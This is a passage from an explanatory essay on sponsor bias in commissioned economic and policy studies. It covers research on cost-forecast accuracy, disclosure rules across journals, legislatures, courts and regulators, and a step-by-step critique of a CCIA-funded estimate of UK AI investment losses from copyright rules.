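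From these answers Barrios and colleagues calculated that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less to readers than an identical one without a conflict. The figure exceeds 28% because readers already suspect some conflicts before anyone discloses them. A simplified version of the calculation is

*d* = *r* ÷ (1 − *q*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the fall in trust, *q* the share of papers that readers assume to have a conflict, and *d* the loss of value. With *r* at 28% and *q* at 39%, the share of potentially conflicted papers in the *American Economic Review*, *d* is 39%. If readers had suspected nothing, it would be 28%, and if they had suspected half of all papers, 44%. Critics writing in ProMarket questioned this assumption about how common conflicts are.

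These figures measure opinions about bias, which may be too harsh or too mild. Barrios and colleagues compared them with the medical literature, the bond-buying papers and answers from a language model, GPT-4 Omni. The model's answers resembled those of economists, but it learned from text that people wrote, so the agreement adds little evidence. Tommaso Valletti, a co-author, was the European Commission's chief competition economist and publicly criticizes consultancies' work for technology companies.

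### What rules were expected to cost, and what they did cost

Researchers can also check some forecasts of compliance costs against the costs measured afterwards. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the two for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and safety at work. They treated a forecast as accurate if it came within 25% of the outcome. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. The other 11 forecasts were accurate or impossible to classify.

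All of these forecasts came from the agencies that wrote the rules. An agency that wants to regulate has a motive to understate the cost, but these agencies more often overstated it. That result suits the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which partly funded the work and from which Morgenstern was on leave, but the main reason for it does not. Total costs fell below the estimates largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had promised. For EPA and workplace-safety rules, the agencies underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution or risk about as often as they overestimated it. An earlier version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of a 1976 standard for coke ovens, on which industry spent far less than expected mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

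Some forecasts were also too low. The earlier version, which covered 25 rules, lists two whose total cost exceeded the forecast: a pesticide ban and a safety standard for powered platforms, both small. Six rules cost more per unit than forecast. In its vehicle inspection programme, the EPA slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much pollution they would prevent.

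Cheaper methods explain many of the overestimates. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 permits sold for about $150. Plants had found that they could burn far more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought possible. Regulators setting a limit for a toxic chemical in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

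Harrington and colleagues excluded industry's own forecasts because they expected companies to exaggerate. Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) summarises reviews that covered both industry's and regulators' forecasts.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Forecasts that proved too high |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | Industry | 4 of 5 |
| The same | EPA | 3 of 5 |
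| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 of 12 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 14 of 28 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Regulators | 16 of 40 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the actual cost. Hodges and Eban Goodstein argued in The American Prospect that economists of every kind overlook innovation when they forecast the cost of environmental rules. The White House Office of Management and Budget found a more even record, with 12 forecasts too low and 12 about right. Industry forecasts do worse than government forecasts in this table, but the only review that compares them on the same rules shows a difference of one rule in five.

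Simpson, an EPA economist, warns that counts like these can mislead even if nobody is biased. Suppose nine rules each cost 80 and a tenth costs 280. An honest forecaster who predicts the average, 100, for each rule will be too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome can also mislead. If a rule forecast to cost 100 is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the forecast is right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Simpson's own test found no clear bias, but with only 18 rules it could easily have missed one.

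In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 later studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in a substantially different way from the one the agency predicted. A forecast such as ECIPE's, which assumes that cloud customers will rewrite their software or pay more for a European provider, can go wrong in the same way.

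### Railways, roads and bridges

Forecasters of public works costs usually want the project to go ahead, and they tend to make the opposite error and underestimate costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them and were 28% higher on average across the whole sample. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

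*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) did the same for traffic on 210 projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts were on average 106% higher than actual passenger numbers. A railway with average errors in both cost and traffic would cost about three times as much per passenger as forecast. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but they erred in both directions, and traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast.

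The 106% figure leaves out two German railways that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. Including them lowers it to 65%. The conclusion that rail forecasts were too high holds with or without them, but the size of the gap depends on how analysts treat extreme cases, as it did with bond buying. The sample is also small, with only 27 railways, chosen because data on them existed.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would fall on both sides and shrink as forecasters learned, but the errors in rail forecasts did neither in 30 years. They conclude that strategic misrepresentation, or lying, best explains the cost underestimates. They concede that they have not finally proved this, which would require interviewing many forecasters about their intentions. Simpson's uneven costs cannot explain the pattern, because they would make honest cost estimates too high more often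 than too low.

Another innocent explanation, which economists call the winner's curse, does fit. Officials who choose among many projects and build the ones that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose costs planners happened to underestimate, even if no planner cheated. This can't easily explain why rail errors are so much larger than road errors, but differences in how governments award the money might. Rail projects more often have to win a vote or a competition, while much American road money reaches the states by formula.

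Some forecasting errors have nothing to do with the forecaster's interests. Danish road forecasters adjusted their models to the oil crises of the 1970s, when traffic fell, and kept the adjustment after traffic recovered. Their average error grew from 3% to 55% within about ten years.

### How a gap arises without fraud

Sponsors can pick experts who already agree with them, as ECIPE's clients may have done. The Bundesbank pattern is consistent with this. So is the tobacco result, because the industry may have invited people to its events who already had doubts, as well as creating new doubters. In such cases, the payment determines which opinions are backed by a detailed study.

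A study's question and scope also affect its findings. According to TranspariMED, the Cochrane reviewers named the framing of questions as a common way for sponsors to influence results. For public works, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe "salami tactics", in which promoters leave safety or environmental costs out of the first budget and add them later, one by one. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, later acquired safer crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost. Studies that count only a technology rule's costs also influence the result by limiting the scope.

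Sponsors and authors also choose the comparison. A drug company can test its product against a placebo or against the best competing drug. In policy research, the equivalent choice is the counterfactual, or the starting year, as in the net neutrality dispute.

Researchers also use judgement when they choose assumptions and models. Central bankers more often used models that simulate the whole economy from theory, while academics more often relied on statistical patterns in past data. The gap between the two groups' findings remained after Fabo and colleagues allowed for this, so model choice explains at most part of it. Barrios and colleagues think that motivated reasoning, the tendency to find weaknesses in results one dislikes, fits their survey better than bribery does, because a fee a hundred times larger reduced trust only slightly more. However, their survey shows what readers suspect,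 and motivated reasoning is hard to observe directly.

Control over publication is the easiest form of sponsor influence to document. Fabo and colleagues cite a study by World Bank researchers which found that aid payments were followed by jumps in deposits in offshore financial centres. The study passed internal review, but according to *The Economist* higher officials blocked it, and the bank released it only after a long delay. If sponsors shelve results they dislike, published results will on average favour them even when every study is done honestly. Authors who expect this may also choose safer topics.

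Finally, an interest in the result can affect how a study is worded. Central bankers used more positive adjectives in their abstracts than academics did, even for effects of the same size. In drug trials, the conclusions were more favourable than the results warranted. A sponsor's publicity can describe the findings more favourably still, as CCIA's did with ECIPE's cloud scenarios.

### The sponsors' reply

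Sponsors and think tanks answer that funding does not make a result wrong. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, lists studies that technology firms funded during the EU's debates on platform law. ITIF told SOMO that it was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" to suggest that ITIF's conclusions depended on its funders, and noted that it had criticised large technology companies. Oxera said its conclusions were its own assessment and did not represent any company's view.

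The evidence partly supports this reply. Company trials did as well as others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding. If sponsored and independent trials are otherwise alike, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 100 of every 127 favourable sponsored results would have been favourable without the sponsor. Regulators with no client also misjudged costs, often badly. A reader can learn little from a study's funding about whether a particular multiplication in it is correct.

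SOMO answers that each organisation may sincerely believe its analysis, but that companies fund it because it generally supports their position. Both claims can be true, because ITIF is defending the honesty of a single study while SOMO is describing which studies exist. ITIF's reply is therefore a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but a poor reason to treat a set of sponsored studies as a fair sample of expert opinion.

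SOMO's list does not measure bias either, because SOMO, which campaigns against corporate influence, selected the cases and included no matching group of unsponsored estimates. The list includes an ECIPE report for Google that put the loss from new platform rules at €85 billion of GDP and two million jobs, and a Copenhagen Economics study for Google that put the loss from limits on personalised advertising at €76–106 billion a year. All the consultancy studies on the list were critical of the rules.

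### What carries over to technology studies

The only direct evidence on bias in technology consultancy studies comes from individual cases like these and those from telecom, antitrust and AI. The measurements from medicine, central banking, environmental rules and transport don't cover such studies. The direction of the effect probably applies to them too, because it appears in fields with very different sponsors, including governments. The finding that the gap widens when researchers have more freedom to choose data and assumptions probably applies as well. This suggests that economy-wide forecasts are more vulnerable than an engineer's estimate of the hours needed to move one application.

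These figures can't be used to estimate how much a sponsor changes a technology policy forecast. The Cochrane ratio measures how often a result is favourable, the 39% measures readers' trust, and the rail figures measure error without comparing sponsors. The gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates is the closest comparison, but it compares employees with outsiders on one policy whose effects had already happened. Commissioned forecasts usually concern a rule that nobody has tried, so there is less data to contradict an assumption that favours the sponsor.

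Researchers could test directly whether sponsors change the findings of technology studies. They could gather every numerical forecast made about a single law, such as the Digital Markets Act, record who paid for each and what its author had argued before, and compare the results by funder. The main obstacle would be finding independent forecasts for comparison, because independent economists seldom publish a single total for the cost of a bill. It would help to include forecasts paid for by the law's supporters and to get access to studies that sponsors never released.

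## What do authors and sponsors have to disclose?

Testing for sponsor bias requires sorting forecasts by funder, which is only possible if the payments are public. Disclosure rules depend more on where a study is used than on the study itself. The same paper can include a full statement of its authors' interests in a journal but none in a letter to a regulator.

A reader may want to know who paid for the study, who else funds its authors, how much control the client had, and what other studies the client commissioned but never published. One client may see a report only when it comes out, while another chooses the assumptions and approves the text.

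### Economics journals

The American Economic Association (2012), which publishes several of the field's leading journals, has the strictest rules. Its *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to state who financed the research and to name every interested party that has given them $10,000 or more over the past three years. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the article. Access to data counts as support, and the rules extend to partners and close relatives. Authors must also say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. If a contract forbids them to name a client, they must say that such a contract exists.

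The journals publish these disclosure statements with the articles. If an author leaves something out, the editors can reverse an acceptance or attach a notice to a published paper. The association's executive committee decides on any further action.

The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Examples* covers doubtful cases. If a company wants to see the results only to protect confidential data, the author must still disclose its right of review. An author funded by a pro-market foundation must name the foundation even if the money paid for a different project. In unclear cases, authors should ask whether they would be embarrassed if a journalist discovered what they had left out.

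Most commissioned studies never go to a journal. The association urges economists to follow the same principles in testimony and newspaper articles, but it can't enforce this. Some economists disclose more than they have to. Anja Lambrecht of London Business School, for example, publishes a general statement of interests, *Disclosure Statement* (2026), which lists grants from Google and CCIA, consulting for Amazon, Google and Meta, and a post at Compass Lexecon, and links to CCIA's list of members. The statement gives no amounts or dates, so a reader can't tell a day's consulting from a long retainer. It also doesn't cover rights of review, which differ from paper to paper.

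CCIA disclosed that it sponsored the €115 billion cloud estimate but not that it sponsored the €600 billion copyright study, which it called "independent". The word may be accurate if the clients left the consultants free to reach their own result, but most readers will take it to mean that no interested party paid. CCIA could have avoided the ambiguity by stating who set the question, who could comment on drafts and who could stop publication. The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that readers care about these details.

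### Congress, the courts and the FCC

Witnesses before the US House of Representatives must disclose some government funding but not private funding, which matters most in technology disputes. *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), a form completed by a technology-policy witness, reproduces the rule. Witnesses who do not speak for a government must list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from the past 36 months. In January 2021, the House added a question about fiduciary roles, such as being a director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Dark-money think tanks dominate House Foreign Affairs witness list* (2021).

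The House does not ask about money from companies, so an economist whose think tank gets half its budget from a platform can truthfully leave the funding question blank. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) warned on its form that witnesses who break the House rule by knowingly concealing material information commit a crime. Many witnesses still disclose little. According to Responsible Statecraft, 89% of the think-tank witnesses before that committee between 2021 and 2024 worked for organisations that took foreign government money, and more than half of those witnesses disclosed none of it. It also reports that another third of think-tank witnesses came from organisations that name no donors. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the 89% presumably covers only think tanks whose donors are known. Some of this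 nondisclosure may be lawful, because witnesses have to list only payments related to the hearing.

Organisations that are not parties to a case in a federal appeals court can file a brief as an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. They must say whether a party's lawyers wrote the brief and whether a party helped pay for it, and they must name any other contributors except their own members. A trade association can therefore file a brief that one of its members paid for without naming that member. The rule covers only the brief, so an *amicus* can also cite a commissioned study without saying who paid for it.

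Judges tried to close part of this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) describes a proposal to name association members who had joined less than a year earlier and gave more than $100 towards an amicus brief. This would have stopped companies from joining an association just to fund a brief anonymously. The judiciary withdrew the proposal in March 2026 after its Executive Committee raised concerns. The advisory committee then voted 5–1 to drop the provision because naming new members might discourage them from taking part and nobody knew how common the evasion was. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reports that the next committee unanimously approved the narrower version in June.

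The National Taxpayers Union objected in *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* that the proposal would have exposed anyone who gave an organisation as little as $100. The proposal covered only money meant for the brief, as the article acknowledges elsewhere. The privacy concern is still serious. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had good reason to fear reprisals.

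At the FCC, a lobbyist who meets officials about a pending rule must usually file a memorandum within two business days. The memorandum must list everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments, according to the eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* (the text of the rule as of June 2026). The FCC does not ask who paid for the data. Staff can demand corrections, and since 2011 the agency's Enforcement Bureau has been able to fine offenders.

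In 2011, the FCC's *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* asked for comments on requiring filers to name the real parties behind a filing, because the existing rules did not show whose interests a visitor to the agency represented. According to the FCC, AT&T said the burden would outweigh the benefit, while Verizon favoured a limited rule based on one used by a federal appeals court. Free Press wanted groups to name every backer who gave more than a certain amount.

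A later staff report, written under Tom Wheeler, FCC chairman from 2013 to 2017, again recommended such a rule. In Multichannel News' *FCC Proposes Comment-Disclosure Regime*, the president of the Phoenix Center complained that the agency would be judging motives instead of the quality of the work, and noted that the center did not file comments. Yet the FCC later relied on the center's net neutrality research, and a rule that covered only filers would miss any study that reached the agency through someone else's citation.

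### Brussels and London

The EU's Transparency Register comes closer to covering commissioned studies. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* counts "commissioning and carrying out research" as lobbying when it aims to influence EU policy. Companies on the register must name the intermediaries that lobby for them and report the cost of each within a band, such as €100,000–199,999. Intermediaries must name their clients and the proposals they work on.

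A think tank may not count as an intermediary, though, because the definition requires a contract to advance the client's interests, and think tanks usually say that they advance only their own views. Those that register as non-commercial bodies have to name only contributors that provide more than 10% of their budget and more than €10,000. In 2022, for example, CCIA paid $100,000 for research on advertising technology to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank with revenue of nearly $5 million. ICLE was not on the register, but even if it had been, it would not have had to name CCIA, which provided about 2% of its revenue.

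Anyone can complain that a registrant has broken the code of conduct. The register's secretariat can remove the offender and bar it from registering again for up to two years. Removal matters because EU institutions require registration for some kinds of access. The agreement exempts submissions in legal and administrative procedures, such as merger reviews, and replies to officials who ask for specific expertise.

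British consultations have no general rule requiring respondents to disclose who funded the studies they submit. Departments often ask representative bodies to summarise whom they represent, which can identify a trade association's members but not the client behind an attached study. There is no penalty for leaving out the client. Britain's lobbying register requires consultants to name the clients for whom they contact ministers or permanent secretaries, but it does not cover research. Readers therefore rely on the officials who write up the evidence to identify sponsors. In the copyright and AI assessment, officials identified the funders of only some studies.

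| Setting | Who paid for this study? | Who else funds the authors? | What control did the client have? | What did the client not publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Economic Association journals | Yes | Interested parties, from $10,000 over three years | Any right to review the paper | No |
| US House testimony | Only federal or foreign government money | Only federal or foreign government money; fiduciary roles | No | No |
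| *Amicus* briefs in US appeals courts | Non-members who paid for the brief, but not for studies it cites | No | Whether a party's lawyers wrote the brief | No |
| FCC meetings | No | No | No | No |
| EU Transparency Register | Clients and cost bands, if the author is an intermediary | Other clients, or contributors above 10% of the budget | No | No |
| UK consultations | No | No | No | No |

None of these rules covers studies that a client kept private. In Epic's case against Apple, a court had to order the disclosure of such studies.

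### The Digital Markets Act workshops

How well a disclosure rule works also depends on what officials do with the answers. In March 2024 the European Commission held public workshops where outsiders could question six gatekeepers about their compliance with the Digital Markets Act. The Commission received nearly 4,000 registrations on a form that asked people to declare any links to the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, SOMO and the German group LobbyControl obtained the list through a freedom of information request and checked it against court records, lobbying registers and the companies' own statements.

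Silva, Vranken and Bank reported in *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network* that about one in five registrants had a link to a gatekeeper. They came from 34 law firms, 22 lobbying firms, 17 trade associations, ten economic consultancies and eight think tanks. Including the gatekeepers' own employees, the share was 26%, while business users and civil society groups together made up about 20%.

The groups also claimed that most of the links were undisclosed, but part of that claim later proved wrong. CCIA sent SOMO evidence that it had declared its members when it registered, and the groups learned that the Commission had left most participants' answers out of the file it released. SOMO removed the passage about CCIA and acknowledged in a correction that many registrants had disclosed their links. But it left the claim that most of the links were undisclosed in the summary below the correction.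 Corporate Europe Observatory, which published the same research, still had the claim about CCIA on its website in November 2025, without the correction. The German news site heise had repeated the original finding in its *Lobbycontrol*.

The one-in-five figure still holds, because the groups did not use the form's answers to calculate it. It is a broad measure, though, and treats everyone at a law firm as linked if the firm has recently done competition work for a gatekeeper. SOMO's comparison of 388 company representatives with about 80 Commission officials is weaker. The 388 is the sum of separate counts for six workshops, so a lawyer who attended two for different clients would count twice. The number of people who hid a link is unknown.

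According to Silva and colleagues, a representative of ACT, the app developers' association funded largely by Apple, spoke at the workshops without mentioning that funding. A scholar from ICLE, which Amazon helps to fund, asked Amazon whether complying was costly, and nobody mentioned the connection. Participants who filled in the form honestly disclosed their interests only to the Commission, which used the answers mainly to allocate seats and made few checks. The groups proposed that speakers declare their interests before they talk, which would inform the audience and take almost no effort.

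### Who pays the critics?

Critics of company-funded research can have corporate funders themselves. In July 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, published *Google Academics Inc.*, which listed 329 papers on policy questions that mattered to Google and said that Google had funded all of them in some way. The authors had not disclosed the funding in 66% of cases. A year earlier, Oracle, which was suing Google over the use of its Java software in Android, had confirmed to *Fortune* that it helped fund the group's Google Transparency Project. Google replied to the report by pointing out that the campaign refused to name its corporate funders.

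Oracle's money may well explain why the campaign examined Google's academics and not Oracle's, but it does not make the count wrong, since anyone can look up a paper and see whether it mentions Google. A separate problem is that the 66% includes academics who had received nothing themselves but worked at or with an institution that Google supported, and some of them objected to being listed. Among authors whom Google had funded directly, 26% had not disclosed it. That figure is the better one to compare with a rule like the American Economic Association's, which concerns money that the author received.

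Corporate Europe Observatory publishes a list of its funders, mostly foundations, and takes no money from companies. Under the economists' policy, a foundation with a political stake in the subject is also an interested party, so an author it funds would have to declare the funding. A company can also fund its opponents. Silva and colleagues disclose that Apple provided 1.5% of the annual budget of the digital rights network EDRi, which has filed complaints about Apple's compliance with the Digital Markets Act. The size of a contribution matters because a list of donors alone would put EDRi and ACT in the same category.

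### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is supposed to make advisers more careful and readers more sceptical. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both ideas with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating its value accurately. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some participants learned about the second arrangement.

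| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

In the experiment by Cain and colleagues, participants who knew about the advisers' conflict of interest discounted the advice by $2.67 more. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimates ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. As a result, the advisers earned more and the participants earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to do so once they have disclosed the conflict. A sponsor that expects readers to discount its forecast has the same incentive to inflate it.

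Later experiments had more mixed results. The same three researchers found the effect again in 2011, in experiments on estimating house prices. In 2013 Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that it reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser, and Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose a conflict often avoided the conflict when they could. Consultancies that depend on repeat business are more like the advisers in these last two studies than the anonymous advisers in the jar experiment, at least where an opponent will check their work.

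Experiments on how disclosure affects readers of research also disagree. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. When a summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half those for a government-funded trial. Disclosure lowered the doctors' trust in rigorous trials as much as in poor ones, so it did not help them judge the evidence.

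Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which only some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Across about 3,000 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts, the statements made no difference to the quality ratings, even when the authors had declared a conflict. Reviewers may have paid little attention to the funding because they had the whole paper to judge, and they may also have been unsure what to do with the information.

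## How can a reader check a commissioned model?

Disclosure shows who paid for a forecast, but not whether the forecast contains a mistake. A reader can often check for mistakes with only a calculator, as long as the consultancy printed its inputs. It is best to work in a fixed order. The reader first finds the full report and its method note, writes the headline figure as a formula, lists each input with its source, and marks the inputs that the sponsor supplied. The reader then checks the counterfactual, separates gross effects from net ones, changes one input at a time, and looks for an outcome that somebody has already measured.

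Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) is a good study to practise on. CCIA commissioned it during the British dispute over text and data mining (TDM). It estimates how much investment Britain would lose in 2025 without a copyright exception for commercial TDM. Europe Economics printed every number it used, whereas Public First kept back key values in its model for Microsoft. The study's mistakes are therefore easier to find, and they don't show that Europe Economics was less careful than others.

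### From the press release to a formula

CCIA announced the study on 6 June 2025 in *New Research Shows the Importance of Copyright and AI Regulation* (2025). The same day, Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025) put the potential loss at 20–40% of Britain's expected AI investment. The report puts it at 17–38%. The difference is only rounding, but it raised both ends of the range. The news story also leaves out the survey questions and the source of each input, which are in the report.

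Europe Economics expected worldwide AI investment of $320 billion in 2025 and gave Britain 2% of it, or $6.4 billion. It classed 67.5% of that, $4.3 billion, as sensitive to the copyright rule. It put the equivalent British figure for 2024 at $3.2 billion. Without an exception, it assumed, this sensitive investment would either stay at $3.2 billion in 2025 or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion. The loss is therefore $1.1–2.4 billion. As a formula,

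loss = *u* × *s* × (*W*₂₀₂₅ − *k* × *W*₂₀₂₄),

where *u* is Britain's share of world investment, *s* the share sensitive to the rule, *W* world investment in each year, and *k* the sensitive investment that Britain gets in 2025 without an exception, as a multiple of the 2024 amount. With the study's numbers this becomes 0.0135 × (320 − *k* × 235), in billions of dollars. Setting *k* to 1 gives $1.1 billion, and 0.6 gives $2.4 billion.

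In the formula, Britain's share and the $320 billion appear in both the loss and the total, so they cancel out. The 17–38% therefore depends only on the sensitive share, the growth rate of world investment and *k*.

### Where each number came from

| Input | Value | Source in the study | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment, 2025 | $320bn | *Financial Times* article | Planned spending by four American companies |
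| World AI investment, 2024 | $235bn | Interpolated between 2021 and 2025 | The two end points measure different things |
| Britain's share | 2% | None | Nearer 3% in 2024 and 1.7% in 2025 |
| Share sensitive to the rule | 67.5% | CCIA's survey | Respondents estimated tasks, not money |
| Sensitive investment without an exception, as a share of 2024's | 60–100% | CCIA's survey for the 60%, an assumption for the 100% | Leaves out any growth |

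The $320 billion figure is almost certainly mislabelled. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), a reprint from the *Financial Times*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta forecast in February 2025 that their combined capital spending could exceed $320 billion that year. Most of that money was for data centres and chips, and none of the four companies is British. They actually spent $359 billion, by the Bloomberg count in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

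Europe Economics took its starting figure of $93.5 billion in 2021 from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts private investment in AI companies, such as venture capital. Joining the two series produced growth of 36% a year and a 2024 figure that matches neither. The four companies spent $246 billion in 2024, while private investment in AI companies was $151 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Europe Economics could have noticed the problem from an OECD table in its own report, where venture capital in AI adds up to $123 billion for 2024.

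The sponsor supplied the two inputs that matter most, the sensitive share and the 40% fall, through a survey it had paid for.

### The survey of 500

The polling firm JL Partners questioned 500 developers, investors and others working in British AI. CCIA published the results in *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025) on 1 May, and in the same release urged the government to reject copyright amendments from the House of Lords. Neither the release nor the later report explains how JL Partners found the respondents or how many of them were developers. The respondents know the field, but many are interested parties who would benefit from free access to training data, and a larger sample from the same groups would not have changed that.

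To measure sensitivity, JL Partners asked what proportion of the tasks associated with AI investment rely on publicly available data that may be under copyright. The average answer was 67.5%, which Europe Economics treated as a proportion of the money invested. The two proportions can differ widely, because a single order of chips may cost more than years of engineers' work. "Reliant" is also a loose word, since a firm that builds an app on an American model relies on copyrighted data in a sense, but British copyright law might never affect it. The UK government reported in its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it was not aware of any frontier model training in British data centres, so the work most exposed to the rule was probably already taking place abroad.

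The second question first told respondents that without legal protection for TDM, firms "will be unable to train on publicly-available data without a risk" of breaching copyright, then asked what proportion of tasks would still take place in Britain. The average answer was 59.6%, which Europe Economics converted into a 40% fall. The opening statement steers respondents toward a gloomy answer. It also roughly describes the law they were already working under, so some of them may have imagined a new and stricter rule.

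Respondents were less pessimistic about their own projects than about the sector. Two-thirds said they would have to move projects abroad if other countries had an exception and Britain did not, but only 25% said they would have to move "many". If, for illustration, "many" means half of a firm's projects and the other 41% meant a tenth, about 17% of projects would leave, less than half the 40% that respondents predicted for the sector.

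A reader who looks only for errors in the sponsor's favour will miss choices that work against the sponsor, such as one that lowered Europe Economics' estimate of the loss. Respondents had estimated that 40% of all AI tasks would leave Britain, but the study applied that share only to the sensitive part. If 40% of all British AI investment in 2024 had left, all of it from the sensitive part, the loss would have been about $3.0 billion instead of $2.4 billion.

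### What would happen without the exception?

Britain had no commercial TDM exception when Europe Economics wrote the study, so the scenario without one is the existing law. The natural counterfactual is that investment continues roughly as before. Europe Economics assumed instead that growth in the sensitive part of that investment would stop at once or turn into a steep fall. It also assumed that with an exception Britain would keep exactly 2% of a fast-growing world total. Together, these two assumptions produce the whole loss. The low end, $1.1 billion, is one year's growth, which the model includes only in the scenario with an exception.

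Europe Economics anticipated the objection that investment had grown under the current law. It argued that investors may have been counting on an exception, and that a formal refusal would disappoint them and might lead copyright owners to sue. It also expected the industry to concentrate in countries with clear rules as it matured. These are fair reasons to expect some effect, but none implies that growth would be zero. The British AI sector's contribution to the economy more than doubled in 2024, to £12 billion, with no exception in force. The UK government reported that Britain's share of the world's notable AI models was falling, which supports the study's case, but it listed computing power and energy costs as possible causes alongside copyright.

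Europe Economics calculated the study's smaller losses outside AI in the same way. It assumed that British research spending that uses TDM, about $6.5 billion, would grow by 3% with an exception and not at all without one, which gives a loss of $195 million. It added $31 million for pharmaceutical research, which the research total probably already includes. These losses and a similar one in legal and financial analysis bring the full range to $1.4–2.7 billion.

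The study appeared in June 2025, too late for Parliament to pass an exception that could affect investment from January. The loss is therefore best read as an illustration of one year's effect, not as a forecast for 2025.

### Gross and net

Europe Economics measured only investment in activities that use text and data mining, and said so. It did not subtract the licensing income that copyright owners would lose under an exception, or account for other British projects that would have to compete for the same capital and engineers. Some of the investment would also leave the country to pay for imported chips. The $2.4 billion therefore cannot be compared directly with an estimate of harm to publishers or musicians, because it is a flow of investment and the harm would be a loss of income.

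### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the study's own numbers and changes one input in each row, because a reader who changes several inputs at once will not know which mattered.

| Change | Loss in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $1.1–2.4bn |
| Half as much investment is sensitive to the rule (34%) | $0.6–1.2bn |
| Britain's share is 3%, as in 2024 | $1.7–3.6bn |
| World investment in 2024 was $151bn, Stanford's figure | $2.3–3.1bn |
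| At worst 17% of sensitive investment leaves, not 40% | $1.1–1.7bn |
| Without an exception, sensitive investment grows by 18%, half the world rate | $0.6bn |
| Without an exception, it grows by 36%, the full world rate | Nothing |

Two of the corrections raise the loss. A lower world total in 2024 means faster growth to $320 billion, and the model counts all of Britain's share of that growth as lost. Changing the sensitive share changes the size of the loss but removes it only if the share is zero. Otherwise, only the growth rate without an exception can remove the loss, and Europe Economics never considered a value above zero for that rate.

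An appendix to the study compares its result with two earlier studies of copyright and cloud computing. One estimated that an American court ruling had added $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture capital over two and a half years. Europe Economics converted this to a yearly amount, scaled it down to the size of the British economy, multiplied it by 8.2 for the growth of venture capital since 2011 and by 5 to cover other kinds of investment, and arrived at $1.4–2.5 billion. The last two steps together multiply the estimate by 41, so the match depends mostly on the scaling. A similar calculation from CCIA's own study of rulings in France and Germany gave $575 million. That is about half the low end of Europe Economics' range, yet Europe Economics took the two results as a sign that its estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

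### What happened in 2025

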